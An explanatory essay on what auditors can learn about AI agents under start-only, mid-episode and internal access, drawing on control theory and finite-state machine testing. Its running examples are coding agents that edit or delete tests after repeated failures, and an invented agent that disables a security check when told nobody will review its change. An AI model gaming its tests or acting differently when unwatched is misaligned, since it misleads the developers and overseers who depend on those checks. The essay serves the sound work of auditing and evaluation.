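# What auditors can learn about an AI agent by setting only its starting conditions

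## What an auditor can set, and when

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps. In most current agents, a large language model reads the task, picks an action such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and picks again, until it finishes or runs out of time. An auditor runs the agent and observes how it behaves, usually to look for behaviour that nobody asked for. Coding agents, for example, write software and check it against tests, which are small programs that compare the software's output with the right answer. When the tests keep failing, some agents change the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug.

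What an auditor can learn depends on what the auditor may do, which people usually classify by how much of the model the auditor can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (send inputs, read outputs), grey-box access (some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to words) and white-box access (everything, including the ability to retrain the model). Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

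If an agent works through dozens of steps, it also matters when the auditor can intervene. One auditor may be allowed only to write the task and wait, while another may also pause the run at step 30 and change what the agent reads next. Both have black-box access, since neither sees inside the model, but they can run very different experiments.

### Episodes, histories and policies

An episode is one run of an agent on a task, from setup to termination, and its trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, uses "trial" for an episode and "transcript" for a trajectory.

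*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal version of the rest. At step t the agent has a history h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t), where each o is an observation and each a is an action (the paper also includes any rewards). A policy π gives every possible next action a probability that depends on the history, written π(a_t | h_t), so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. For a language-model agent, the history is mostly the text in its context, which the model reads before it produces the next piece of text. The policy belongs to the model together with the software that runs it in a loop, so the same model in different software is a different agent. The policy stays fixed during an audit.

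Starting conditions, written x, are everything fixed before the agent's first action: instructions, tools, files, the layout of the environment and any rules by which it will respond. The probability of a whole trajectory is then a product in which the environment and the agent take turns:

P(trajectory | x) = P(o_0 | x) × π(a_0 | h_0) × P(o_1 | x, h_0, a_0) × π(a_1 | h_1) × …

An auditor with **start-only access** chooses the starting conditions, x, and then watches the histories that the agent and the environment produce. For a coding agent, the auditor could plant a test that contradicts the written specification, so that no honest solution passes.

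**Mid-episode access** lets the auditor overwrite h_t while the episode runs. Petri, a tool in which one language model audits another, gives the auditor this access. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how the auditing model writes each user message, makes up the results of the target's tool calls, and can return the conversation to an earlier point (a rollback). The target keeps no trace of the abandoned branch. An auditor testing a coding agent might let it fail twice, roll back to the second failure, and substitute a test report in which only one test fails.

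Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, ran an experiment of this type on a small model, Qwen3.5 Flash, which had up to six attempts at each coding problem. After each of the first five failures, they randomly gave the agent either a neutral note or a message urging it to edit the tests. The message raised rule violations by an estimated 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and 9.4 points after the fifth. The confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence that the effect grows is only suggestive. The experimenters didn't need access to the model's internals.

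**Internal access** means reading or changing the model's weights or activations, which compute π. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to the concept of desperation. On a coding task with an impossible time limit, the pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt and spiked when the model considered a solution that games the tests. When the researchers amplified the pattern, the model cheated more on similar tasks. An auditor could amplify the pattern in an agent on its first attempt and count its edits to the tests. But changing the activations also changes the agent's policy, so the count would describe the altered agent rather than the policy under audit.

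### A coding agent with invented numbers

Suppose a coding agent never edits its tests before it has failed five times, but does so in 30% of the episodes that reach five failures. Five failures are the trigger, the condition that must hold before the behaviour appears. On ordinary tasks, the agent fails five times in 1 of every 1,000 episodes. These numbers are invented.

On ordinary tasks, the agent edits its tests in 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.03% of episodes, or about once in 3,300. An auditor who runs 1,000 ordinary episodes has roughly a 26% chance of seeing an edit, and will probably report that the agent doesn't edit its tests. If the auditor instead sets an impossible task, the agent fails five times in every episode, provided it keeps trying, and the auditor sees edits in 30% of episodes.

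An auditor with mid-episode access can save the state of one episode at its fifth failure and restart from there as often as needed. The rate is the same 30%, but each restored run is twenty minutes shorter if each attempt takes four minutes.

| What the auditor does | Access | Chance of a test edit per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples ordinary tasks | Start-only | 0.03% | About 10,000 |
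| Sets an impossible task | Start-only | 30% | 9 |
| Restores a saved fifth failure | Mid-episode | 30% | 9, each 20 minutes shorter |

Restoring is quick but takes some care, because the files and the agent's context have to describe the same moment. The system in *SPROUT* (2026) saves the two together after every turn and forbids background processes, so that everything that must survive is on disk. In *RippleCP* (2026), a save took 4.4 seconds on average for coding agents and a restore took 9.7 seconds. Neither system captures running processes. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a method that does, but warns that its before-and-after checks do not prove the restored state is complete, particularly where outside services are involved. The auditor also has to get the agent to a fifth failure before saving. Ordinary tasks produce one per 1,000 episodes and an impossible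 task produces one straight away, so the saved point will often come from a well-chosen start anyway.

Users would not encounter the 30% rate. To derive the 0.03% from it, the auditor has to know how often the agent fails five times during ordinary work, and assume that failing at an impossible task affects the agent the same way as failing at a merely hard one.

Real agents also tend to have less clear-cut triggers than the invented agent. On tasks with contradictory tests, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38% when Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after failing, so most of the cheating in that experiment did not require repeated failures. The invented agent has a sharp trigger to make the differences in access easy to see.

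### Three senses of "reached"

Whether an auditor who sets only the starting conditions can "reach" test editing depends on what "reach" means. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses x for the starting conditions, which the experimenter chooses, and Z for everything random in the agent and the environment, which the experimenter neither sees nor controls. The failure probability f(x) is the chance, over Z, that an episode started from x ends in the behaviour the experimenter is looking for.

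In the weakest sense, a behaviour is reached if at least one permitted start x makes it *possible*, meaning that f(x) is above zero. For the invented agent, ordinary tasks already meet this condition. Language models meet it very easily, because a model that samples its words gives almost any text at least a tiny probability.

A stronger claim is that some start makes the behaviour *likely*, with f(x) above a threshold the auditor cares about, say 10%. The impossible task meets this threshold. Some ordinary tasks might too, because 0.03% is only an average over all of them. If the five-failure episodes all come from a few broken tasks, those tasks have f(x) near 30% and the auditor only has to rerun them. If the episodes are spread evenly, no ordinary task comes close to 10%.

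An auditor can easily report a possible behaviour as though it were a likely one. From a start with f(x) = 1%, an auditor who makes 300 runs has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, by the formula 1 − (1 − f(x))^n. Reporting that "the agent edited its tests" would then be accurate but would not tell readers how often it does so. Anthropic's guide therefore distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Applied to misbehaviour instead of success, these measures distinguish an agent that can misbehave from one that does so reliably.

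The strongest sense is that an auditor with a limited budget would find the start in question, which depends on the search as well as the agent. Uesato and colleagues looked for starting postures from which a simulated humanoid would fall over. Random sampling took a median of 110,000 episodes to find a fall. With the same agent and the same set of permitted starts, the median was 33 when they chose starts using a predictor trained on earlier, clumsier versions of the agent.

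They also show that an auditor who knew f exactly should repeat the start x with the highest f(x), which takes 1/f(x) episodes on average, or 3.3 for the impossible task. An auditor who doesn't know f and samples at random needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that the failure rate is below ε, which is why large test programmes can miss rare behaviours.

### Where the start ends

What to include in x is a choice, though its boundary has been clear so far. In reinforcement learning, Ng and Jordan's *PEGASUS* (2013) takes a task with random events and rewrites its initial state as (s, p_1, p_2, …), which is the original state followed by an endless list of random numbers. The environment uses these up one by one, so nothing random happens after the start. Uesato and colleagues leave the environment's randomness out of the starting conditions, while Ng and Jordan include it, and both descriptions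 are correct. The important thing in an audit is how much the auditor may specify before the first action.

On the narrow reading, an auditor sets only the instructions, files and tools an agent starts with. Even these can change its behavior substantially. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models small Python tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. Two Claude models never cheated, and the other five cheated in 65% to 100% of episodes. When the experimenters added one sentence to the instructions, stating that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, no model cheated in 280 episodes.

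On a wider reading, starting conditions can include a scripted world that responds to the agent. In ImpossibleBench, the agent may submit up to ten times, and after each failure the system reports which tests failed. Nobody intervenes during the episode, but what the agent reads later depends on what it did earlier. A script can also deliver a particular message after the third failure, which makes a planned intervention part of the setup. The boundary with the narrow reading is blurry, since any test suite is a small scripted world. The earlier definition of starting conditions already covers such scripts, because it includes the "rules by which it will respond". Someone has to write a script in advance, however, whereas an auditor who intervenes during the episode can react to things nobody foresaw.

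In the broadest sense, an agent's starting conditions include a ready-made transcript. Because a language-model agent's history is mostly text, an auditor can supply that history and start the agent in the middle of it. Commercial interfaces allow this more or less by design. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is stateless, so the caller normally sends the whole conversation with every request, and that the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. The auditor could write out five failed attempts instead of having the agent make them.

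In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started with 100 real coding sessions, each cut off partway. In a sample of 90 audits, a judge model rated the continued session as more realistic than another real session in 42% of comparisons. The figure was 43% for the untouched originals and 29% for audits that a model had built from scratch. This is good evidence that starting from a real session makes an audit more realistic. However, the auditing model also wrote user messages and tool results for up to three exchanges after the cut, which is mid-episode access rather than a starting condition.

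If an auditor starts an agent from a transcript, the files must match the events it describes, and the agent might never have produced such a history itself. For some newer models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface also ties each block of the model's saved reasoning to everything that came before it. If an auditor edits an earlier message, the interface either rejects the request or drops the reasoning.

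If the starting conditions can include a transcript of earlier steps and files that match it, an auditor can start the agent from a saved point, such as just after its fifth failure. Much of the difference between start-only and mid-episode access then disappears, so a claim that start-only access cannot reach some behaviour means little without a definition of "the start".

### A behaviour that no setup touches

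Suppose the invented agent has a second flaw. If it receives a message during the task that nobody will review the change before release, it switches off a security check in half of all episodes. It never does this without the message, and none of the auditor's setups includes such a message.

The auditor will see nothing in 10,000 ordinary episodes and 1,000 impossible ones, or in any larger number, because f(x) is exactly zero for every x on the list. By the usual statistics, 10,000 clean runs put the rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That bound is correct for tasks like the ones sampled, but it doesn't apply in a company where such messages go out every Friday.

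On the narrow reading, an auditor with start-only access cannot send the agent a message in the middle of a task. The auditor could put the message in the opening prompt, but the agent might not react to it the same way there. On the scripted-world reading, one extra line of script delivers the message mid-task, so a permitted start gives the behaviour a 50% chance of occurring. The audit still misses the behaviour because nobody thought to write that line.

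Auditors with mid-episode access still have to think of what to try, but they can test their guesses faster. From one saved point, they can try forty different messages at about ten seconds per restore, choosing each one after reading what the agent has just done.

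## What control theory says about reaching behaviour from the start

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and chemical reactors. At least for simple systems, we can use it to work out which states someone can reach by steering throughout, and which they can reach by setting only the starting conditions. An auditor who can set only an agent's starting conditions is like a gunner, who aims once and can't steer the shell in flight.

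The usual simple system is linear:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The state x(t) is a list of n numbers that sums up everything about the past that matters for the future. The matrix A determines how the state changes without input, and the matrix B determines how an input u(t) affects it. An auditor with start-only access chooses x(0) and leaves every input at zero, while one with mid-episode access also chooses the inputs. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations with a language model in similar terms, with the initial prompt as x(0) and later interventions as u.

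Applying the equation t times gives the solution:

x(t) = A^t x(0) + A^(t−1)Bu(0) + … + ABu(t−2) + Bu(t−1)

Only the term A^t x(0) depends on the starting state. *Mathematical Control Theory* (Sontag, 1998) therefore describes the reachable set as the point the system would reach without inputs, plus everything the inputs can add.

### Choosing the start or choosing the inputs

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Rudolf Kalman called a state controllable if some sequence of inputs brings the system from that state to zero in a finite time. His *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968) distinguishes this from reachability, which means that inputs can bring the system from zero to the state. Consider a linear system whose next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state and u is the input. If A and B are both zero, every state is controllable because it drops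 to zero in one step, but no input can move the system away from zero. The two properties coincide whenever A is invertible, which means that the previous state can always be worked out from the current state and the input that led to it.

Kalman's rank condition is the test for whether inputs can reach every state. The matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B]

must have rank n, which means that its columns span all n dimensions. B holds the directions in which the latest input can push the state, AB the directions in which the input one step earlier can push it, and so on. If n steps of inputs leave some direction uncovered, further steps don't help, because A^n is always a combination of lower powers of A.

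For example, the state of a cart on a straight track is two numbers, its position and its speed. At each step the position changes by the current speed, and the input is a push that changes the speed. A push affects the speed at once and the position one step later, so B and AB point in different directions and the rank condition holds. Two pushes can bring the cart to any position at any speed.

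An auditor who chooses only the start doesn't need the rank condition. If A is invertible and there is no limit on the starts, the auditor can reach any end state z by starting from x(0) = A^(−t)z. But this choice also fixes the whole path. For the cart to be at rest at position 10 after ten steps, the auditor has to start it at rest at position 10, where it stays for all ten steps.

Suppose the cart must start at 0, be at 10 after five steps and be back at 0 after ten. Without pushes, a cart keeps a constant speed, so no starting conditions produce this path. A push of 2.5 at the outset and one of −4.5 four steps later do produce it. An auditor who controls the inputs can make these pushes because they choose a new number at every step, rather than two numbers once at the start.

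The same difference matters for agents whose behaviour depends on the route they took. Suppose a coding agent tampers with its tests only if they have passed once and then broken again. An auditor who starts it with broken tests reproduces the files but not the history that triggers the tampering. The comparison with the cart understates how much starting conditions can influence a language model, because a prompt can contain thousands of words, while the cart's starting state is only two numbers. But the auditor still has to choose the whole prompt before seeing the agent do anything.

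When the rank condition fails, the state splits into a part that the inputs affect and a part that they do not, as both Kalman and Sontag show. An auditor can set the second part only at the start. For example, if an auditor can write messages during an episode but cannot change the agent's list of tools, the tools belong to the second part, and no sequence of messages can make up for choosing the wrong ones.

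### Ten steps in one dimension

The starts are limited in any real audit, so being able to reach every end state in principle means little. In the scalar case, where the state is a single number and B = 1, the range of end states that can be reached from limited starts depends heavily on A. The table gives the results after ten steps.

| | A = 0.5 | A = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| End states from starts in [−1, 1], without inputs | About ±0.001 | ±1,024 |
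| End states from zero, with inputs in [−1, 1] | About ±2 | ±1,023 |
| Effect on the end state of an error of 0.001 in the start | About 0.000001 | About 1 |

With A = 0.5, the system halves the starting value ten times, which leaves 1/1,024 of it. To end at 1 without inputs, the auditor would need a starting value of 1,024. The inputs have a much larger effect on the final state because the late ones have had little time to fade. The last contributes up to 1, the one before it up to 0.5, and all the inputs together add up to just under 2.

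With A = 2, both auditors can reach almost the same range of end states, but the start-only auditor must set the start to within about 0.001 to end within 1 of a target. Random noise of up to 0.001 at every step can add another error of about 1, which the auditor can't correct for when choosing the start because the noise hasn't happened yet.

Mid-episode inputs have limits in this system too. From a state of 1, the system doubles to 2 and the strongest opposing input brings it back to 1. From 1.1, the state grows to about 103 in ten steps even if the auditor applies the strongest opposing input every time. Kalman's 1960 paper shows more generally that, with limited inputs, an operator can return the system to zero only from a bounded range of states in the directions that grow. Sontag proves a counterpart in continuous time, that limited inputs can push the state only a bounded distance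 in the directions that decay, however long they act. With A = 0.5 and inputs in [−1, 1], for instance, the inputs can never move the state from zero to 3.

A language-model agent isn't a linear system and has no single value of A, but the effects of its starting conditions could plausibly either fade or grow. If a coding agent rereads the specification before each change, a misleading hint in the setup may stop mattering. If it builds every later change on an early misreading, a small difference at the start can determine how the whole episode goes. An auditor who sees little effect from varying the setup may have varied something whose effect fades.

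### How randomness wears away the start

Agents usually choose their actions partly at random, so the same start can lead to different states. The standard model is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Auditors can compare two starts by the probabilities they give to later states. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap.

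Let κ, called the Dobrushin coefficient, be the largest total variation distance between the next-step distributions of any two states. The coefficient for two steps together is at most the product of the coefficients for each step, a property that *A central limit theorem for temporally non-homogenous Markov chains* (2015) uses for chains whose rules change over time. So after t steps, the distributions from any two starts differ by at most κ^t in total variation distance.

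To see why, imagine two runs from different starts. If κ = 0.9, we can couple their random choices so that they have at least a 10% chance of landing in the same state at every step, and from then on they move together. The chance that they are still apart after 50 steps is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. So if the agent is editing its tests at step 50 in 30% of episodes from one start, the figure from any other start is between about 29.5% and 30.5%.

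Such forgetting is guaranteed if the same fixed distribution makes up at least a share ε of the next-step distribution from every state. *Exponential forgetting of smoothing distributions for pairwise Markov models* (2021) explains that κ is then at most 1 − ε. For example, an agent that had a 10% chance at each step of discarding all its work and restarting from a standard state would meet the condition with ε = 0.1.

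The bound applies to the state at step t, so it doesn't limit what the start can do earlier. A start that causes tampering at step 3 can still cause it in every episode. The bound also covers only the effect of the initial state. An instruction that stays in the agent's context, or a rule for how the environment responds, acts at every step, and its effect doesn't fade in this way.

*Doeblin Curves* (2026) notes that κ often equals 1, in which case κ^t gives no information. This happens whenever two states have no possible next state in common. Without noise, even the scalar system with A = 0.5 has κ = 1. The gap between two starts halves at every step, but total variation counts any two different points as completely different, however close they are.

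Absorbing states, which a process can enter but never leave, are a common reason for κ = 1. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) gives an example from language models. If we treat the end-of-text marker as absorbing, the model can reach no other state after producing it. A single absorbing state needn't preserve the start's influence, since every run may end there, but two absorbing states do preserve it. Suppose a coding agent can finish by submitting either honest work or work with edited tests, and can't undo either submission. Suppose also that a misleading error message at the start makes it submit edited tests at the first step in 20% of episodes, and that it never submits them otherwise. The 20-point difference will still be there at step 5,000.

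The bound also doesn't apply to agents that remember everything, but for a different reason. If the state is the full history, it includes the start, so two runs with different starts never reach the same state. The total variation distance between their state distributions therefore stays at 1 for the whole episode. This doesn't prove that the start still affects the agent's actions, because two different histories can lead to the same action probabilities. *Locally Typical Sampling* cites a 2018 finding that a recurrent language model, an older design, used only about the last 200 words in practice, although nothing in its definition imposed that limit.

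Actual language models have a limited context window, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that they can read at once. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, treat every possible content of the window as a state. When the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest, so the prompt eventually disappears. They prove that the model then settles into a long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. After n tokens, with a window of K tokens, each state's probability is within

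(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

of its long-run value, where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K tokens, and ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down.

This bound is correct but almost useless for audits. The exponent stays at zero until the model has produced two full windows of text, and most episodes are unlikely to last that long. Even after that, the bound barely changes because ε is so small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are about 10^4,699 possible windows, so ε is at most one in 10^4,699.

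Zekri and colleagues also trained a toy model with two symbols and a window of three, small enough that they could compute everything. Temperature sets how randomly the model picks its next token. At temperature 1, the model converged in about 300 steps. At temperature 2 it took about 30, and at 0.2 it hadn't converged after a million. So the start can influence even a model with almost no memory for a very long time if the model picks tokens with little randomness. The mathematics doesn't determine how long the start matters for a full-sized agent, so auditors have to measure it.

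### Writing the interventions into the setup

So far, the start-only auditor has had to leave the inputs at zero. But if the setup may include a scripted environment, the script can also deliver inputs, such as a message after the third failure.

A scripted environment can replace a live auditor whenever the auditor can write down the complete plan beforehand. Let g be a rule that gives the next observation for every possible history. The auditor in a live audit, or the environment in a scripted one, reads the history h_t and shows the agent g(h_t). Every factor in a trajectory's probability is the same in both cases, so the trajectory is equally likely in both. If the auditor would have made some choices by tossing a coin, the script can toss it instead.

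The plan has to include conditions such as "if the agent does X, show Y", because a fixed list of inputs often isn't enough. Suppose the auditor wants the scalar system with A = 2 to end at zero despite noise of up to 0.001 per step. With a fixed list of ten inputs, the error can grow to about 1. The rule u(t) = −2x(t) cancels the current state at each step, so only the last step's noise remains and the error is at most 0.001. The auditor can write down either the list or the rule before the start.

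Sontag's example is a pendulum balanced upside down. In the linear model, the input 3e^(−2t) brings it upright from one particular position and speed. If the initial speed is off by any amount, the angle grows without limit. A suitable rule that computes the input from the current position and speed brings the pendulum upright even after a temporary disturbance.

In practice, the equivalence requires the script to have access to everything the auditor would have looked at. A script that receives only the agent's commands can't replace an auditor who reads the agent's written reasoning before replying. The equivalence also requires that the agent can't find the script. A coding agent that can search its own file system might open the file of planned messages, which couldn't happen if the auditor kept the plan in their head.

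If both hold, the script can even include a language model. In Petri, for example, someone chooses the auditing model and its instructions before the episode begins. An auditor could install that model as a simulated user and call it a starting condition, and its messages would have the same effect as before. Start-only access with unrestricted scripts is therefore far stronger than the gunner's single aim.

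### What a script leaves to mid-episode access

Writing a complete rule for replying to an agent is harder than assuming that one exists. If an auditor distinguishes only three kinds of action at each of ten steps, the agent can produce 59,049 different sequences of actions. That is too many to write a separate reply for each, so scripts use general rules, which can fail in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a coding agent faces contradictory tests and asks the team that owns them for permission to edit them, instead of editing them without asking or giving up. A script that doesn't cover this request might return an error, but an auditor who is present can answer as the team would and see how the agent responds to a refusal.

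The start-only auditor can read the transcript afterwards, add the missing branch and run the episode again. The new branch helps only if the agent reaches the same point again. If the agent writes to the team in one of every 200 episodes, the auditor needs 200 episodes on average to try one new reply.

The agent's own random choices cause this delay. A script can change the odds of each choice by changing what the agent sees, but it can't select which action the agent takes. To study what happens after four particular choices, each with a 10% chance, a start-only auditor has to run about 10,000 episodes. An auditor with mid-episode access can repeat each choice from a saved point until the agent makes the one needed, without replaying the earlier steps. Setting the agent's sampling seed would make its choices repeatable from the start, but the auditor would still have to search for a seed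 that produces the right four.

A script also can't remove anything from the agent's history. It can restore a deleted file, but the agent's context still records the deletion. A rollback undoes the deletion and removes the record of it, so a simulated user inside the environment can reproduce Petri's messages but not its rollbacks.

Replacing the agent's actions lets an auditor reach still more histories. If the agent never takes some action a after a history h, then π(a | h) = 0, and every trajectory that continues from that action has probability zero under every script. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a coding agent that has deleted a test file would admit it when asked. If the agent never deletes test files, no script can create that situation. The environment could delete the file itself, but then the agent would be explaining someone else's deletion. The auditor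 has to replace the agent's action with a deletion during the episode, or start from a prefilled transcript that contains one. In both cases the agent continues from an off-path history, and its answer shows how it would behave after an action it never takes.

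## What start-only experiments can identify in principle

An auditor usually has to infer an agent's unknown policy from its episodes alone. This is the reverse of the problem in control theory, where the system is known and the task is to work out which states it can reach. To identify the policy, the auditor must rule out every other policy that could have produced the same episodes.

The oldest results on when this is possible concern finite-state machines, which have a fixed list of states. At each step the machine receives an input, which determines, along with the current state, the machine's output and next state. A language model with a limited context window is roughly a machine of this kind, except that its outputs are random and it has an enormous number of states.

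### Machines that nobody can open

In "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who can send inputs to a machine and read its outputs but cannot look inside. He proved that no finite set of experiments identifies a completely unknown machine. Fields explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) that this is because the observations so far could cover all of a small machine or only part of a larger one. So experiments can establish a minimum number of states for the machine, but not a maximum.

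Engineers who test communication software avoid this problem by assuming a maximum number of states. Lee and Yannakakis point out in *Conformance Testing* that without this assumption, a test of any length may fail to reach the "bad" part of the machine.

Knowing the size doesn't always help much. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* gives Moore's example of a combination lock with n states, which opens only after the right n − 1 inputs in a row. A wrong input sends it back to the start. With d possible inputs, the experimenter may have to try all d^(n−1) combinations. That is a million for a lock with six decimal digits, and about 10^28 for an agent that misbehaves only after one particular sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 50,000.

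If the lock's outputs stay the same until it opens, mid-episode access hardly helps. An auditor who saves the lock's state after three digits avoids retyping them, but can't tell whether they were right. A status message would help. This is Lee and Yannakakis's term for an input that makes the machine output its current state, and it is the finite-machine version of internal access. With status messages, the auditor could check each digit separately and open the six-digit lock in at most 60 tries.

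### Tests fixed in advance and tests that adapt

Suppose the auditor has the machine's complete design and only needs to find out which state it is in. The auditor can use a fixed test, which is a list of inputs chosen beforehand, or an adaptive test, in which each input may depend on the outputs so far.

Lee and Yannakakis use a machine with three states. Input a leaves the state unchanged and produces 0, 1 and 0 in states 1, 2 and 3. Input b moves the machine to the next state (from 3 back to 1) and produces 1, 1 and 0 in those same states. The fixed test ab produces 01 from state 1, 11 from state 2 and 00 from state 3, so it always identifies the starting state. An adaptive tester can stop after a if the output is 1, because only state 2 produces a 1.

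Adapting saves one input in one case out of three in that machine, but only an adaptive experiment can succeed in the following machine. Each cell gives the output and the next state.

| Current state | Input a | Input b | Input c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, state 1 | 0, state 1 | 0, state 1 |
| 2 | 0, state 2 | 1, state 2 | 0, state 1 |
| 3 | 1, state 3 | 0, state 3 | 0, state 3 |
| 4 | 1, state 4 | 0, state 3 | 1, state 4 |

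An adaptive tester can always identify the starting state with two inputs by sending a, then b if the output was 0 or c if it was 1. No fixed list of inputs can do this, however long. A list containing only a's never separates state 1 from state 2. If the first input other than a is b, states 3 and 4 give the same output and end in the same state, so no later input can separate them. If it is c, the same happens to states 1 and 2.

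Lee and Yannakakis (1994), in *Testing finite-state machines*, show how much longer and harder to find fixed tests can be than adaptive ones. For some machines, the length of the shortest fixed test grows exponentially with the number of states. Deciding whether a fixed test exists is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays practical as the machines grow. For adaptive tests, Yannakakis shows that the time needed to decide whether one exists grows only as dn log n, and that the test needs at most about n² inputs.

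An adaptive test doesn't require mid-episode access, because a scripted environment can run it. For a known machine, the script needs only one branch per starting state. The difference in what auditors can identify therefore depends on whether they can fix only a list of inputs or can also script the replies.

The advantage is also less clear for agents that act at random. In *Distinguishing Tests for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Machines*, Alur, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis found that deciding whether a fixed test exists is still PSPACE-complete for such machines. Deciding whether an adaptive test exists is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. An adaptive test may still exist where a fixed one doesn't, but finding it can be infeasible.

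### What a reset adds

*Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes another theorem of Moore's: for some machines, any two states can be told apart by some experiment, but no single experiment, even an adaptive one, reveals which state the machine started in.

For example, a machine might have three states and two inputs, *a* and *b*. Input *a* produces 1 only in state 3, input *b* produces 1 only in state 1, and both produce 0 otherwise. Both inputs send the machine to state 1. If a tester sends *a* and sees 0, the machine was in state 1 or 2. Further inputs can't show which, because the machine is now in state 1 either way. The tester could find out by sending *b* to a second copy in the original state.

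Interviewing an agent creates a similar problem. After the agent answers one question about its failed attempts, that answer stays in its context and may influence its next answer. With mid-episode access, the auditor can avoid this by restoring a saved point and putting the next question to a copy that hasn't answered the first.

An auditor with start-only access has a weaker tool, a reset that returns the agent to a known start. Beginning a new episode does this if no memory files or outside services carry anything over. Lee and Yannakakis explain how to use a reliable reset to check a machine against its design. For every state, the tester resets the machine, sends the inputs that should lead to that state, and then sends inputs that distinguish it from the others. The tester checks every transition in the same way. The number of inputs grows as dn³, and for some machines no method does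 better. Without a reliable reset, the known efficient methods are randomised and need a number of inputs that grows as dn³ + n⁴ log n.

Learning an unknown machine is harder than checking a known design. Yannakakis credits Dana Angluin with a polynomial-time method for machines that have a reset, and Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire with a randomised one for machines that don't. Both methods rely on a teacher who checks each proposed model of the machine and, if it is wrong, supplies an input sequence that proves it. For a combination lock, that sequence would be the combination. These results don't contradict Moore's because they depend on the teacher's help. Auditors have no such teacher, and a reset alone doesn't reveal rare triggers.

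### Recovering what an agent wants

Auditors can learn much more if they can assume that the agent pursues its goals competently. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward, the numerical value it places on each outcome, from its behaviour. Behaviour in one environment is never enough to identify the reward, because it is always consistent with the agent valuing all outcomes equally and so having no reason to prefer any action.

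Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this ambiguity by letting the observer choose several environments. The follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), resolves it with several tasks.

For example, suppose a coding agent values an honest pass at 1, a failure at 0, and a pass with edited tests at some unknown r in between. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, since stretching or shifting all the values doesn't change the agent's choices. If an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and editing the tests always gets a pass, the agent should edit them when r is greater than p.

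The auditor can now find r by varying only a starting condition, the difficulty of the task. If the agent edits at p = 0.5 but not at 0.75, r lies between the two. Two more tasks, at 0.625 and then 0.5625, might narrow the interval to between 0.5625 and 0.625. Each task halves the interval, so ten tasks locate r to within 1/1,024.

This precision assumes that r is the same in every task, that the agent always takes the better option, and that it knows p. Real agents could easily violate the last assumption. If an agent with r = 0.6 believes that its honest attempts succeed 80% of the time when the true figure is 50%, it won't edit, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that r is below 0.5. The auditor can't tell from a single set of choices whether an agent dislikes cheating or is overconfident.

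### Recovering what an agent knows

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an auditor can reconstruct the rules of its environment from its choices alone.

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a flaky test passes with probability P each time the agent reruns it, and the agent knows P. The auditor gives the agent the goal of either opening file A first and then getting at most r passes in ten reruns, or opening file B first and then getting more than r. A competent agent opens the file paired with the more likely outcome. If P = 0.3, the chance of at most two passes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. The agent therefore opens B when r = 2 and A when r = 3, so the auditor can infer that P is around 0.3. The auditor only needs to see the first action of each episode.

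Richens and colleagues prove the result for environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the rules never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it sees the state completely. The agent must choose deterministically. Its chance of achieving any goal with up to n successive steps must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The error in the estimate of P is then at most

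√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.3 and n = 101, the bound is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that does half as well as possible. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, it is about 0.0045 for the perfect agent, more than four times P, so the agent may meet the conditions with almost no information about such events.

An auditor provably can learn nothing about the environment's rules from an agent that is optimal only for the immediate next step. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked better than the theorem guarantees. The trained agents failed some goals completely, which makes the theorem's error bound uninformative, but the average error was still low and shrank at the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

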